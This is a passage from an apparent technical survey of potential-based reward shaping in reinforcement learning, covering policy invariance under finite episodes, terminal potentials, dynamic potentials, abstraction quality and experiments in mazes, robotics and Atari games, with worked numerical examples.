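The survey suggests taking the potential from the target network and updating it less often than the value estimates. It presents both as design ideas that still need testing.

Information from outside the agent's experience can remove this circular dependence. The free-space model includes the goal from the beginning, so its potential rises towards the goal even if the agent has never received the reward there. With uniform blocks, the designer also marks the goal, but the model needs a recorded chain of crossings that leads to it. If exploration never reaches the goal, the explored blocks all get about the same low value, so the potential is nearly flat across them.

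A vision-language model can recognise a half-open drawer as progress even if the agent has never fully opened one. But it compares only images the agent has collected. If the gripper has never moved the drawer, every image shows the drawer closed, so the model's comparisons can reflect only how close the gripper is to the handle.

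## Does the optimal policy really stay the same in practice?

The proof of policy invariance assumes that a run goes on forever, so that the discounted potential of its last state shrinks to zero. Training runs are finite. Some end because the agent reaches a goal, and others because the designer resets the agent after H moves. The shaped return of a run with H moves is

G + γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy's return. But the final state s_H depends on what the agent did, so the term containing Φ(s_H) can change which policy is best.

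### When the last state keeps its potential

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One action leads to g₁, which has no reward, and another leads to g₂, which has a reward of 100. The potential is 1,000 in g₁, 10 in g₂ and 0 where the agent chooses. With shaping, entering g₁ earns 1,000γ and entering g₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers g₁, despite its lack of reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In an endless run, later shaping rewards would cancel the 1,000γ.

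In his 2010 thesis, Grześ proposed giving no shaping reward for the final move. This doesn't solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one move earlier. If the state before g₁ has a potential of 1,000, the agent collects it on the way and never gives it back. The 2017 remedy keeps the final shaping reward but sets the potential of the final state to zero. The agent then gives back on its last move whatever potential it has built up.

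The rule also applies to a state where a time limit stops the run, but that state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Grześ also shows that equal potentials at all goals are enough if there is no discounting and every run ends at a goal, because shaping then adds the same constant to every run's total reward.

A nonzero final potential can also create new equilibria when several agents learn together. Grześ gives the example of a two-move game for two agents with three possible endings, worth 10, −10 and 9. The ending worth −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first agent can switch to the route that leads to 9. If the −10 ending has a potential of 100 and there is no discounting, it becomes worth 90, and neither agent gains by switching. The proof that shaping preserves Nash equilibria therefore also requires a final potential of zero.

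In R-max, by contrast, the leftover term is useful. When R-max plans, a run in effect ends at the first state it has not explored enough. The potentials of well-explored states cancel, so only those of unexplored states affect where the agent goes next. Grześ concludes that unexplored states need only non-negative potentials, while explored terminal states need a potential of zero. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov required admissibility, a stronger condition that Grześ traces to an error in their algebra. A map that shows nonexistent walls can give potentials below the true values, but these would not make R-max too pessimistic as long as they are not negative.

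### Failed runs with equal returns

Cipollone and colleagues accept that setting the final potential to zero preserves the optimal policy, but object that it removes useful guidance. In a task that rewards only reaching the goal, every failed run then has the same return, −Φ(s₀), no matter how close the agent came to it.

In the three-room corridor, for example, the abstract values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Suppose the designer stops each run after 50 moves.

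| Run | Return from the task | Shaped return, last state keeps its potential | Shaped return, final potential of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal on move 30 | 0.747 | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| Stops in C | 0 | −0.205 | −0.81 |
| Stops in B | 0 | −0.265 | −0.81 |
| Stops in A | 0 | −0.320 | −0.81 |

With a final potential of zero, the agent still has some guidance at first. For a table-based learner, the potential acts like starting values that are higher near the goal. But each failed run ends with an update towards zero, so repeated failure lowers these values. If the last state keeps its potential, the agent in effect receives an extra reward of Φ(s_H) at the cut-off, which doesn't fade. Cipollone and colleagues compared the two versions in an eight-room maze, using the same abstract values, and found that keeping the final potential worked noticeably better.

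### One learner explores and another learns the task

The prize can change the optimal policy, so Cipollone and colleagues do not use the shaped learner's policy as their final answer. They train two learners on the same moves:

1. The exploring learner chooses an action, usually the one with its highest estimate.
2. The agent carries out the action and observes the reward r and the next state s'.
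3. The exploring learner updates its estimates with r + F.
4. The second learner updates its own estimates with r alone.

For example, when the agent walks from room A into room B, the exploring learner receives 0.081 and the second learner receives 0. When the agent reaches the goal, the exploring learner receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second learner receives 1. After training, the designer keeps the second learner's policy.

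Cipollone and colleagues prove that this policy converges to the optimal one as the number of moves grows, whatever the quality of the abstraction. The second learner must use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from moves that a different policy chose. Q-learning can do this, but SARSA would estimate the value of the exploring learner's policy instead. The exploring learner must also have some chance of trying every action in every state.

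The scheme needs no extra moves, which is an advantage for a physical robot, but it doubles the number of updates. The second learner also has to spread the goal reward backwards without shaping, and benefits only from the exploring learner's choice of moves.

### When one learner is enough

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* argues that goal-reaching tasks do not need the second learner. Its theorem states that shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within H moves. With one goal state g and a reward of 1 for reaching it, a short calculation shows why. A run that reaches the goal on move n has the shaped return

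γ^(n−1) + γ^n Φ(g) − Φ(s₀) = γ^(n−1) [1 + γΦ(g)] − Φ(s₀)

The factor in square brackets is the same for every such run, so as long as it is positive, a policy that reaches the goal sooner still has a higher return.

The paper tests this in the eight-room maze, with at most 70 moves per episode and 300,000 in total. Over ten runs, a single Q-learner with shaping performed better than the two-learner scheme. One likely reason is that the single learner's final policy uses the shaping rewards directly.

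But the theorem compares only policies that reach the goal, and a learner can also choose one that doesn't. Suppose γ is 0.99, the designer stops runs after 100 moves, and every state except the goal has a potential of 2. The goal has a potential of zero. Leaving out Φ(s₀), which both policies subtract, the shaped returns are as follows:

- An agent that hovers away from the goal until the cut-off earns 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 2 ≈ 0.73.
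- An agent that reaches the goal after 95 discounted steps earns 0.99⁹⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.385.

Hovering gets the best return with shaping, although it earns nothing in the original task. Each move that stays away from the goal gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, and over an endless run these discounted losses add up to 2. The agent has lost only about 1.27 when the episode is cut off after 100 moves, so it avoids the rest.

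The proof excludes this case by assuming that the potential is highest at the goal, a condition the theorem does not state. If the goal also had a potential of 2, reaching it would earn about 1.15, more than hovering. But abstract values do not normally meet this assumption, because V̄ is zero at the goal and higher in the states that lead to it.

Abstract values can still be safe if they are small enough. With a goal reward of 1 and a goal potential of zero, the slowest run that reaches the goal in time earns γ^(H−1), while a hovering agent earns at most γ^H times the largest potential. Reaching the goal in time therefore always beats hovering if no potential exceeds 1/γ, or about 1.01 here. The corridor's values meet this condition because they only go up to 1. If the designer multiplied them by ten, hovering in room C for 100 moves would earn 3.66, compared with 0.747 for the shortest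 route.

One learner is therefore enough for a goal-reaching task if the potential is on the same scale as the reward and the agent can reach the goal reliably. In a task where even good policies often fail, staying in a high-potential state could still look better than trying to reach the goal.

A Q-learner can also avoid the problem by treating the time limit as an interruption instead of an end. It makes the usual update for the last move, including the estimated value of the next state, before the reset. Its estimates then describe runs that continue until the goal, so the original proof applies, and only true terminal states need a potential of zero. This is harder for methods that learn from the total return of each episode.

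### Tasks without a single goal

For other tasks, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* gives a condition on the length of the runs. Let δ be the difference in value between the best policy and the second best, Φ_max the largest potential and R_max the largest reward, and let no potential or reward be negative. The best policy of the endless task stays best with shaping and a cut-off if

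H > log_γ [δ / (Φ_max + R_max / (1 − γ))]

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a largest potential and reward of 1, H has to be above about 917.

Most of this length accounts for the rewards that the cut-off removes, not for shaping. With a potential of zero everywhere, the formula would still require 916 moves, and raising the largest potential to 100 increases that only to about 985. If a designer cares only about the task with its time limit, it is enough that γ^H Φ_max stays below δ, which takes 459 moves with the same numbers.

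The condition is hard to check, because a designer who knew the values of the two best policies would already have solved the task. Preserving the order of all policies is harder still, since δ then becomes the smallest difference between any two policies of unequal value. The paper calls this requirement very restrictive. Its Atari experiments change the shaping formula, for instance by giving no shaping reward when the agent stays still, so these theorems do not apply to them.

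### Potentials that change during training

The sum over a run has another weak point when the potential changes. A state's potential enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two have to cancel. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that they still do if the program uses the same number both times:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

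Here t and t' are the times when the agent arrives in s and s'. Suppose a room has a potential of 0.5 when the agent enters, and an update raises it to 0.7 while the agent is inside. When the agent leaves, the program has to subtract 0.5. If it looks up the new value and subtracts 0.7, the agent loses 0.2 that it never received. The agent with multigrid shaping lost 0.1 on its first success in this way.

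Devlin and Kudenko prove that the agent's policy can settle even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had believed. They demonstrate this with random potentials that never stabilise. Their proof sums rewards over an endless run, so it too needs a final potential of zero when episodes end.

The plan-based potential depends on the agent's history whenever the agent leaves the plan. In the simple version that Devlin and Kudenko used for several agents in 2016, a state off the plan has the potential of the last plan state visited. Suppose the agent in the flag maze is at step 4 and picks up flag E, which takes it off the plan with a potential of 4. It then picks up flag F and reaches step 5.

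If the program stored the old state's potential of 4, the shaping reward for picking up F is 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95. If it instead recalculates that potential from the updated history, it gets 5, and the reward becomes 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. The simple version therefore meets the condition only if the program stores each state's potential when the agent arrives there.

The original rule by Grzes and Kudenko, which uses the array *Max*, meets the condition even without this precaution. On arrival, the program makes sure that the array entry for "room E, flags C and E" equals the potential it has just used. Picking up F doesn't change that entry, so a second lookup still gives 4.

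*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* does not class a potential that depends on the current plan step as dynamic. The program can add the last plan step to the state description, and the potential is then a fixed function of this larger state. The simple version therefore does not need the 2012 result, but the version with the array *Max* does, because the array's entries can rise from one episode to the next.

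Even when the condition holds, a changing potential can temporarily distort a learner's estimates. The correct shaped value of an action is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so Q-table entries learned at different stages of training may have different potentials subtracted from them. Suppose "left" has a true value of 0.7 and the agent tries it when the potential is 1, so its entry is −0.3. The potential then falls to 0, and the agent tries "right", which has a true value of 0.5 and gets an entry of 0.5. "Right" now looks better, and an ε-greedy agent tries "left" again only when it happens to pick it at random.

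Devlin and Kudenko note that such effects are temporary for a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence. With several agents, different exploration can lead to a different equilibrium.

### Preserving only where the agent ends up

In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) give up policy invariance. They argue that many robotics tasks do not need the exact optimal policy, as long as the robot ends up in the right place. Their final-volume-preserving shaping may change the route, but the new optimal policy must eventually stay inside the set of states where the original optimal policy would stay, which they call the optimal final volume.

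They illustrate the advantage with an agent that has to move right to a flag and grab it. The discount is 0.7, and the flag's position has a potential of 0.5. In one episode, the agent moves right to the flag but leaves without grabbing it. It earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for arriving and loses 0.5 for leaving, a loss that is discounted to 0.35 one move earlier. The two cancel, so the estimate at the start doesn't reflect that moving right was a good idea. If the agent instead receives a plain reward of 0.5 for being at the flag's position, nothing cancels it, and it spreads back to the start.

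The construction is for tasks in which every move that ends in a target set earns a reward of 1. All other moves may earn any shaping reward up to some limit Δ below 1. An agent that stays outside the target set can then earn at most Δ/(1 − γ), while one that takes t₀ moves to reach it and stays there earns at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1 − γ). Going to the target is therefore better if

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀−1))

With Δ = 0.5 and a target 100 moves away, the discount factor must be above 0.993. The designer may raise it to meet this condition.

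The method would fail in the corridor, where reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1 and ends the run. If each move in room C earned 0.5, an agent with a discount of 0.99 could collect a discounted total of about 50 by staying in that room.

Schubert and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table until it is close to a target. They wrote the plan by hand as a sequence of states, using a model without noise. The robot could not simply follow this plan because its arm moved at random in a tenth of the time steps. The shaping reward has a maximum of 0.5, and it rises with the agent's progress along the plan and falls with its distance from the plan. For comparison, they multiplied the same function by 50 and used it as a potential.

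They trained 40 agents with each method and counted an agent as successful if its average final distance over 30 test runs was within the margin. With the relaxed shaping, some agents succeeded after about 300 training episodes. None of the agents with plan-based potentials or without shaping succeeded within 1,500. Results were similar on two other pushing tasks and two pick-and-place tasks, except that one of the 40 agents with plan-based potentials learned the easier pushing task. With a different learning algorithm, the relaxed shaping had a slight advantage on an easy pushing task and a large one on a harder task.

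The size of the potential may explain part of this gap. It can reach 25, while the highest true value in the task is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that holds the box still near the target loses up to 2.5 per move from shaping, more than the reward of 1 for having it there. Schubert and colleagues compared functions of different shapes and widths, but always with a scaling factor of 50. A factor of 20 would have lowered the highest potential to 10 and might have made the plan-based potential more competitive.

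The simple guarantee also doesn't cover their experiments. With γ = 0.9 and shaping rewards of up to 0.5, the inequality holds only for targets at most seven moves away. A second result allows lower discount factors if the agent can reach a higher reward every few moves, and a reward that rises along a plan may well meet this condition. But Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always possible to construct such a reward function.

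### Whether a learner reaches the optimal policy

All these guarantees describe which policies would be optimal, or where an optimal policy would lead. For Q-learning to reach an optimal policy, the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often while the learning rate gradually falls to zero. No training budget fully meets these conditions. In the flag maze, SARSA without shaping never came close to the best policy in 100,000 episodes.

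The two-learner scheme has the same limit. Suppose the potential is so large that the exploring learner learns to hover five moves from the goal. It picks one of its four actions at random ten per cent of the time, so it takes each action it doesn't prefer with probability 0.025. If it otherwise always turns back, it needs five such moves in a row to reach the goal, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. The convergence proof still applies because this probability is not zero. But in a million moves, the second learner would almost certainly never receive the goal reward, and if its table started at zero, every entry would still be zero.

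## How does the quality of the abstraction affect learning speed?

Learning time depends on how well the potential describes the ground MDP, and policy invariance does not limit that time. Researchers have proved results about this dependence for planning and for a few kinds of learner, but they measure the quality of a potential in different ways.

### Fewer sweeps for a planner

When the ground MDP is fully known, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the value table by at most γ, so an initial error of E₀ shrinks to at most γⁿE₀ after n sweeps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* applies this bound to shaping. If the table starts at zero, E₀ is the largest absolute value of V* without shaping and the largest difference between V* and Φ with shaping. So if Φ is closer to V* than zero is, shaping reduces the number of sweeps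 needed to guarantee a given accuracy.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the target error is 0.01. If the initial error is 1, about 458 sweeps are enough to guarantee the target, because 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is about 0.01. If the initial error is 0.1, about 229 are enough. The number of sweeps saved grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in initial error, so each halving of that error saves about 69 more.

These numbers are upper limits, and they can be very loose, as in the corridor with three ten-cell rooms. The largest error in its abstract values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 is 0.086, in the first cell of C, so the guaranteed number of sweeps falls from 458 to about 215. But to bring every error below 0.01, value iteration needs only 30 sweeps when it starts from zero, because each sweep carries the goal reward one cell further, and 28 when it starts from the abstract values.

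The result also concerns computation rather than an agent's experience. Each sweep updates every state from known probabilities and rewards. A learner has no such model and can update only the states it visits, so the number of moves it needs depends mostly on where it explores. The bound doesn't account for exploration and measures the potential's quality only by its largest error in any state. A potential that is perfect along the route to the goal but off by 1 in one remote dead end therefore gets no better guarantee than no potential.

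### From sweeps to samples

For a Q-learner with a table, a potential acts as a first guess at the values, so a good guess should reduce the experience needed. The paper makes this argument without bounding the number of moves. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in proportion to how well each action turned out. They often subtract a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, from the measured outcome. The paper also shows that shaping with Φ has the same effect in these methods as using Φ as the baseline, provided that Φ is zero at the end of each run.

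Suppose an agent in some state chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their values are 0.8 and 0.7. Under the usual rule, trying the first action changes the agent's preference for it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and trying the second changes that preference by −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35, each multiplied by the learning rate. The average change is 0.025 towards the better action, which is much smaller than the individual changes. With a potential of 0.75 in that state, trying either action changes the preference by exactly 0.025, so the agent needs far fewer tries to learn which action is better.

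However, the average update is the same with and without the potential. For a policy gradient method that learns from the returns of whole runs, shaping therefore makes the updates less noisy but does not guide the policy towards a goal it has never reached.

Few papers state how much shaping can reduce the experience a learner needs. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* names Gupta and colleagues' *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) as an exception. They bound the regret, which is the total return a learner loses over all episodes compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, extends one that adds bonuses for trying actions it has little data on, and uses a value estimate to adjust those bonuses. According to the first paper's short account, a good estimate makes the regret depend less on the length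 of the episodes and the number of states.

The result assumes that the estimate, multiplied by some number β, is at least V* in every state. The corridor's abstract values nearly meet this condition with β = 1. The worst case is the last cell of A, where V* is 0.818 and V̄ is 0.81, so β has to be about 1.01. With an abstract discount of 0.5, V̄ in A would be 0.25 and β would have to be about 3.3. If the abstract model left out the only route to the goal, V̄ would be zero in states whose true value is positive, and no β would be large enough.

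The bound also applies to an algorithm that uses the estimate in its exploration bonuses, so it doesn't cover a Q-learner that adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to its rewards.

### Two measures of a good abstraction

Cipollone and colleagues ask whether an abstraction produces a good exploration policy. They take the policy that is optimal with shaping and measure the most value it loses in any state of the original task, which they call the exploration loss. The loss can be positive because they let the last state of an interrupted run keep its potential, which can change the optimal policy.

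Their first measure of quality concerns the borders between abstract states. Let W(z, z') be a single number that stands for the value of entering z' from z. The abstract value approximation ν is the smallest error for which such numbers exist:

|W(z, z') − V*(s')| ≤ ν

This has to hold for every ground state s' in z' that the agent can enter directly from z. In the sixteen-cell maze, ν is zero. An agent that enters B from A always arrives in a cell with value 0.729, and one that enters from D arrives in a cell with value 0.656. The two numbers can differ because W depends on both rooms. If A had a second doorway into B, through the upper row, agents coming from A could arrive in either cell. The best single number would then be halfway between the two values, and ν would be about 0.036.

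Values inside a room do not affect ν. In the corridor, V* varies from 0.747 to 0.818 within room A, but ν is zero because neighbouring rooms meet at only one pair of cells.

The second measure, the abstract similarity ε, compares the policy that is optimal with shaping to one that is optimal without it. From any ground state, each policy has some probability of staying in the current abstract state for k steps and then entering a neighbouring abstract state z'. The value of ε is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities over all ground states, z' and k.

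These two numbers are enough because the value of an option that leaves the abstract state z depends mainly on where it leads and how long it takes. Cipollone and colleagues show that in a task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, this value is within ν-sized errors of

Σ γᵏ p(z', k) [1 if z' is a goal, otherwise 0, + γW(z, z')]

where the sum runs over all neighbours z' and durations k. Two policies that leave with similar probabilities therefore have similar values. The difference for one option is at most 2|Z|(ε + γν)/(1 − γ), where |Z| is the number of abstract states. Since the loss can recur with every later option, the bound on the exploration loss has another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

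exploration loss ≤ 2|Z|(ε + γν) / (1 − γ)²

If ε and ν are both zero, the policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal in the original task. Otherwise the bound is rarely informative. The task with eight rooms has a discount of 0.98, so the factor in front of ε + γν is 2 × 8 / 0.0004 = 40,000. The loss cannot exceed 1 in such a task, so the bound is informative only if ε + γν is below 0.000025. In a deterministic maze, ε can jump from 0 to 1 because one policy leaves a room after ten moves and the other after eleven.

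*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* correctly criticises the bound for growing with the number of abstract states, which makes it useless for abstractions with around 100,000 states. The example with eight rooms shows that the discount can also make the bound uninformative for small abstractions.

More fundamentally, the bound cannot predict learning speed because a small exploration loss shows that the shaped task has a suitable optimal policy, but not how many moves the agent needs to find it. If runs never stop early, or if their last state has a potential of zero, policy invariance makes this loss zero for every potential, including a random one. A designer also cannot calculate ε in advance, since this requires the optimal policies with and without shaping.

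The measure ν is still useful for choosing where to draw the borders. A designer who knows that two doorways connecting the same two rooms are at very different distances from the goal can split one of the rooms so that each part has one of the doorways.

### Same preferences, different level

A potential of V* + 1 ranks all states correctly, but its largest error is 1, so the bound for value iteration is no better for it than for a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko find that whether such a shift affects a learner depends on the initial Q-values and on the reward the task gives for ordinary moves.

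Suppose every entry of the Q-table starts at Q₀ and every ordinary move earns r. The first update for a move from s to s' compares the old entry Q₀ with the target r + F + γQ₀. The entry rises if the target is higher, which means

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

An ε-greedy agent tends to repeat an action whose entry has risen and avoid one whose entry has fallen. The potential therefore guides the agent best if moves to a higher potential satisfy this inequality and other moves don't.

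Suppose γ is 0.95, r is 0 and Q₀ is 1, and two neighbouring cells have potentials of 0.4 and 0.44. The agent should move from the first cell to the second. The table shows the targets of the first updates with the original potential and with one that is lower by 1 in every non-terminal state.

| Move | Original F | Target | Shifted F | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 0.44 | 0.018 | 0.968 | 0.068 | 1.018 |
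| Staying at 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| From 0.44 to 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.89 | −0.01 | 0.94 |

With the original potential, all three targets are below the initial entry of 1. Even the right move therefore lowers its entry, and the agent tries every other move before repeating it. After the shift, only the right move raises its entry. If the entries start at −1 instead, even staying in place raises the entry under the original potential, so the agent may keep walking into a wall.

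Adding a constant c to the potential changes every shaping reward between non-terminal states by γc − c. Müller and Kudenko write the constant as c = b/(γ − 1), so that every such reward changes by b, and choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The inequality then becomes F > 0, where F is the shaping reward from the original potential, and no longer depends on the initial values or the ordinary reward. In the example, b is 0.05 and c is −1, so c cancels the initial value of 1. If each move gives a reward of −1 and the table starts at zero, b is 1 and c is −20, the discounted sum of an endless series of those rewards.

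Müller and Kudenko tested shifted versions of a potential on a grid. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, which gives perfect guidance in a grid without obstacles. They used initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1 and gave each agent 250,000 steps. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, agents whose potential was shifted to match their initial Q-values learned the best policy quickly. All the others showed no improvement, although their potentials encoded exactly the same preferences.

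With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift again gave the best results, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The potential of a terminal state must stay at zero, so a shift of −20 gives the agent a shaping reward of 19 or 20 for any move that ends the episode. Müller and Kudenko also treated the cut-off after 250 steps as an end, and some agents learned to return to the place where time had run out. Treating the time limit as an interruption would avoid this problem, but a real terminal state other than the goal would still bring the same false bonus.

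The shift also worked with DQN, though a network's initial values are harder to control. Untrained networks usually gave values between −1 and 1. With a discount of 0.99, these change the best b by at most 0.01, so the reward per step matters much more. In Cart Pole, an agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, so the formula gives a b of about −1. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster and performed better than agents without shaping, while those with a positive b scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 per step, the formula gives about 1. That value worked best over ten runs, and of the others only b = 0 solved the task reliably.

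The effect on terminal states may explain part of these results. With b = 1, ending an episode brings a bonus of about 100. This helps in Mountain Car, where the episode ends when the car reaches the hilltop, but hurts in Cart Pole, where it ends when the pole falls.

Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot replace the shift. A move into the goal raises its entry only if the potential just before the goal is below the goal reward minus (1 − γ)Q₀. With a goal reward of 1 and initial values of zero, this limit is 1. The corridor's potential in room C is exactly 1, so it is slightly too high.

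### How coarse to make the model

The designer also has to balance the better guidance of a finer abstract model against the extra computation needed to solve it, as *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* points out.

Suppose the designer divides the corridor's thirty cells into equal blocks and chooses the abstract discount to match the length of a block. The potential of each block then equals V* in its last cell. The number of value updates below is the number of blocks times the number of sweeps needed to solve the model.

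| Cells per block | Blocks | Value updates | Largest error of Φ | Reward for entering the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.253 | none |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 30 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

If a single block covers the corridor, the potential is the same everywhere and gives the agent no guidance. With smaller blocks, the potential becomes more accurate and the agent crosses borders more often, but each crossing brings a smaller reward. With one cell per block, the potential equals V*, so the agent gets guidance on every move. But the abstract model is then the corridor itself, so solving it leaves the agent nothing to learn.

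Shrinking the intervals increases the number of blocks faster when there are more variables. Halving every interval in Burden and Kudenko's experiments would raise the number of blocks from 2,500 to 10,000 in Mountain Car, which has two variables, and from 40,000 to 640,000 in Catcher, which has four. An agent that learns the abstract model from experience also needs enough steps to visit the blocks. In Catcher, the agent explored for 500 episodes of at most 500 steps, which gives at most about six steps per block on average. With 640,000 blocks, the same amount of exploration would leave most of them unvisited.

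Fine models can also produce rises in potential that are too small to earn a positive shaping reward. The rise must be greater than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ, which is about 0.009 with a discount of 0.99 and a potential of 0.9. Müller and Kudenko therefore use an exponential potential, which raises a fixed number to the power of the original potential. The rise in the original potential needed for a positive reward is then the same at every level, about 0.003 with a base of 32.

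Using smaller abstract states has opposing effects on Cipollone and colleagues' bound. Smaller states tend to have more uniform borders, which lowers ν, but there are more of them, which increases the factor |Z|. The bound can therefore get worse even when the abstract values improve.

Burden and Kudenko chose their block sizes by experiment but report results for only one size per task, so their results do not show how much learning speed changes between a coarse grid and a fine one. The trade-off is still plausible, and the corridor shows why it arises.

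### Rooms with correct and false doors

Cipollone and colleagues measured the effect of a good abstraction in two grid mazes, one with four rooms and one with eight. The agent's moves fail 4% of the time. The abstract model has one state per room, and its moves fail 10% of the time. The ground discount is 0.98 and the abstract discount is 0.9, which fits rooms that take about five moves to cross (0.98^5 ≈ 0.9).

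One study compared a shaped learner with ordinary Q-learning and with Delayed Q-learning, a version that collects several samples before each update and has a proven upper limit on the experience it needs. In the four-room maze, all three learned the task fairly easily within 60,000 moves. In the eight-room maze, ordinary Q-learning failed to converge within 300,000 moves, while the shaped learner converged steadily and faster than Delayed Q-learning.

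How much the abstraction helped thus depended on how hard it was to find the goal without help. The comparison with Delayed Q-learning was also fairer than it would have been with the number of samples per update that the algorithm's theoretical guarantee requires. That number made the algorithm far too slow, so Cipollone and colleagues tried smaller ones and used 15.

They then gave the learner two wrong models of the eight-room maze. The first had a false connection from the pink room to the goal, which gives the pink room a value close to 1. The second also had a false connection from the blue room to the pink one. Each agent had 400,000 moves, and each result is an average over ten runs.

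Learning became slower as the number of errors grew, but the agents reached the desired policy with all three models. The maze, the learner and the mapping f were the same each time, so the differences in speed reflect the quality of the model. The measure ν cannot predict this slowdown because it depends only on f and V*, which makes it identical for the correct model and both wrong ones. Any formula that predicts the slowdown has to take the abstract transitions into account.

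In the robot task with two rooms to visit, Cipollone and colleagues used the values of the grid model to shape a neural network learner. They report that the shaping helped the robot explore even though it can receive a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions. The regions of that map touch in several places, so the method does not depend on single doorways. But they averaged only five runs, and their plot shows the policy of the exploring learner, which, unlike the second learner, is not guaranteed to converge.

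### Three Atari games

Arcade games are harder to abstract than mazes, which have obvious rooms. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* tests handwritten abstractions in three Atari games. The learner is a DQN with a simple, fully connected network that reads the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which contain quantities such as the player's position. The paper compares three versions: this DQN with shaping, the same DQN without shaping, and a DQN that learns from the screen using a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Each version ran ten times for 50 million steps.

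In Freeway, the player crosses a road with ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. The abstraction is an empty road with 177 states, most of them positions between the two sides. In Q\*Bert, the player jumps between 21 tiles to change their colours while being chased by enemies. The abstraction records the player's position and the colour of each tile, but leaves out the enemies. In Venture, the player searches a hall for rooms, collects a treasure in each and must get out alive. The abstraction covers only the hall and treats a room as finished once the player has entered it.

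| Game | Abstract states | Result with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 177 | Faster learning than without shaping, but a lower final score than the image network |
| Q\*Bert | 1,172,830 | Same score as the image network with about a quarter of the interactions |
| Venture | 106,929 | Best score of all versions by a wide margin |

The paper concludes that the quality of the abstraction is important, since the simplest abstraction brought the smallest improvement. But points are also easy to earn in Freeway and Q\*Bert, while a player in Venture has to carry out a long plan before earning any. The paper gives this as another reason for the large gain in Venture. Freeway also had less room for improvement, because the simple network already reached more than 85 per cent of the image network's score without shaping.

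The number of abstract states does not measure quality either. The Venture model is less than a tenth the size of the Q\*Bert model and brought a larger improvement. To isolate the effect of quality, an experiment would have to compare several abstractions in the same game, as Cipollone and colleagues did in their maze.

The saving of three quarters in Q\*Bert comes from shaping and colour conversion together. The game's colours change from level to level, and the best version of the learner converts them all to one standard pair before they reach the network. In a separate test, shaping and conversion each improved the score greatly on their own, though conversion alone gave more variable results.

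The shaping rewards in Q\*Bert also depart from the usual formula. The abstract and ground discounts are both 0.99, so the formula gives a shaping reward of zero to every move that is optimal in the abstract model, as in the corridor with equal discounts. The program replaces this zero with 0.1. On the same scale, the reward for colouring a tile is 0.05, and the penalty for stepping away from the remaining tiles is at most about 0.02. An agent could therefore gain about 0.08 by stepping away and back over tiles it has already coloured, much like the bicycle that circled its starting point. The high scores suggest that this did little harm in practice, but policy invariance is no longer guaranteed.

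In Venture, the abstract discount is 0.98 and the learner's is 0.99, so progress through the hall earns a positive reward without such a correction. The program multiplies this reward by 1,000, so each move earns up to 10 points, compared with 200 for a treasure. The program gives no shaping reward for moves outside the hall.

The designers deliberately used no shaping inside the rooms of Venture. The monsters there are aggressive, and the quickest safe route to the treasure and back out depends on where they are. Shaping based on a map of an empty room would have guided the agent along the shortest path, wherever the monsters were. The designers could not model the monsters well enough, so they let the agent learn to fight them from the game's own rewards.

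## What happens when the abstraction is wrong?

A mistake in the abstraction does not change the optimal policies, but it gives the learner wrong initial value estimates. If the estimates are too high in some part of the task, the agent goes there, finds no reward, and lowers them slightly with each move. It settles on a better route only once its estimates for the overrated states fall below its estimate for that route, and this can take longer than the whole training run.

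### A door that does not exist

Suppose a plan includes a nonexistent door in the far wall of a room, and the room therefore has a potential of 3. The only real exit leads to a region whose states have a value of 2. The room has 25 cells, the agent has eight actions, and no move in the room gives a reward. The discount γ is 0.99 and the learning rate α is 0.1.

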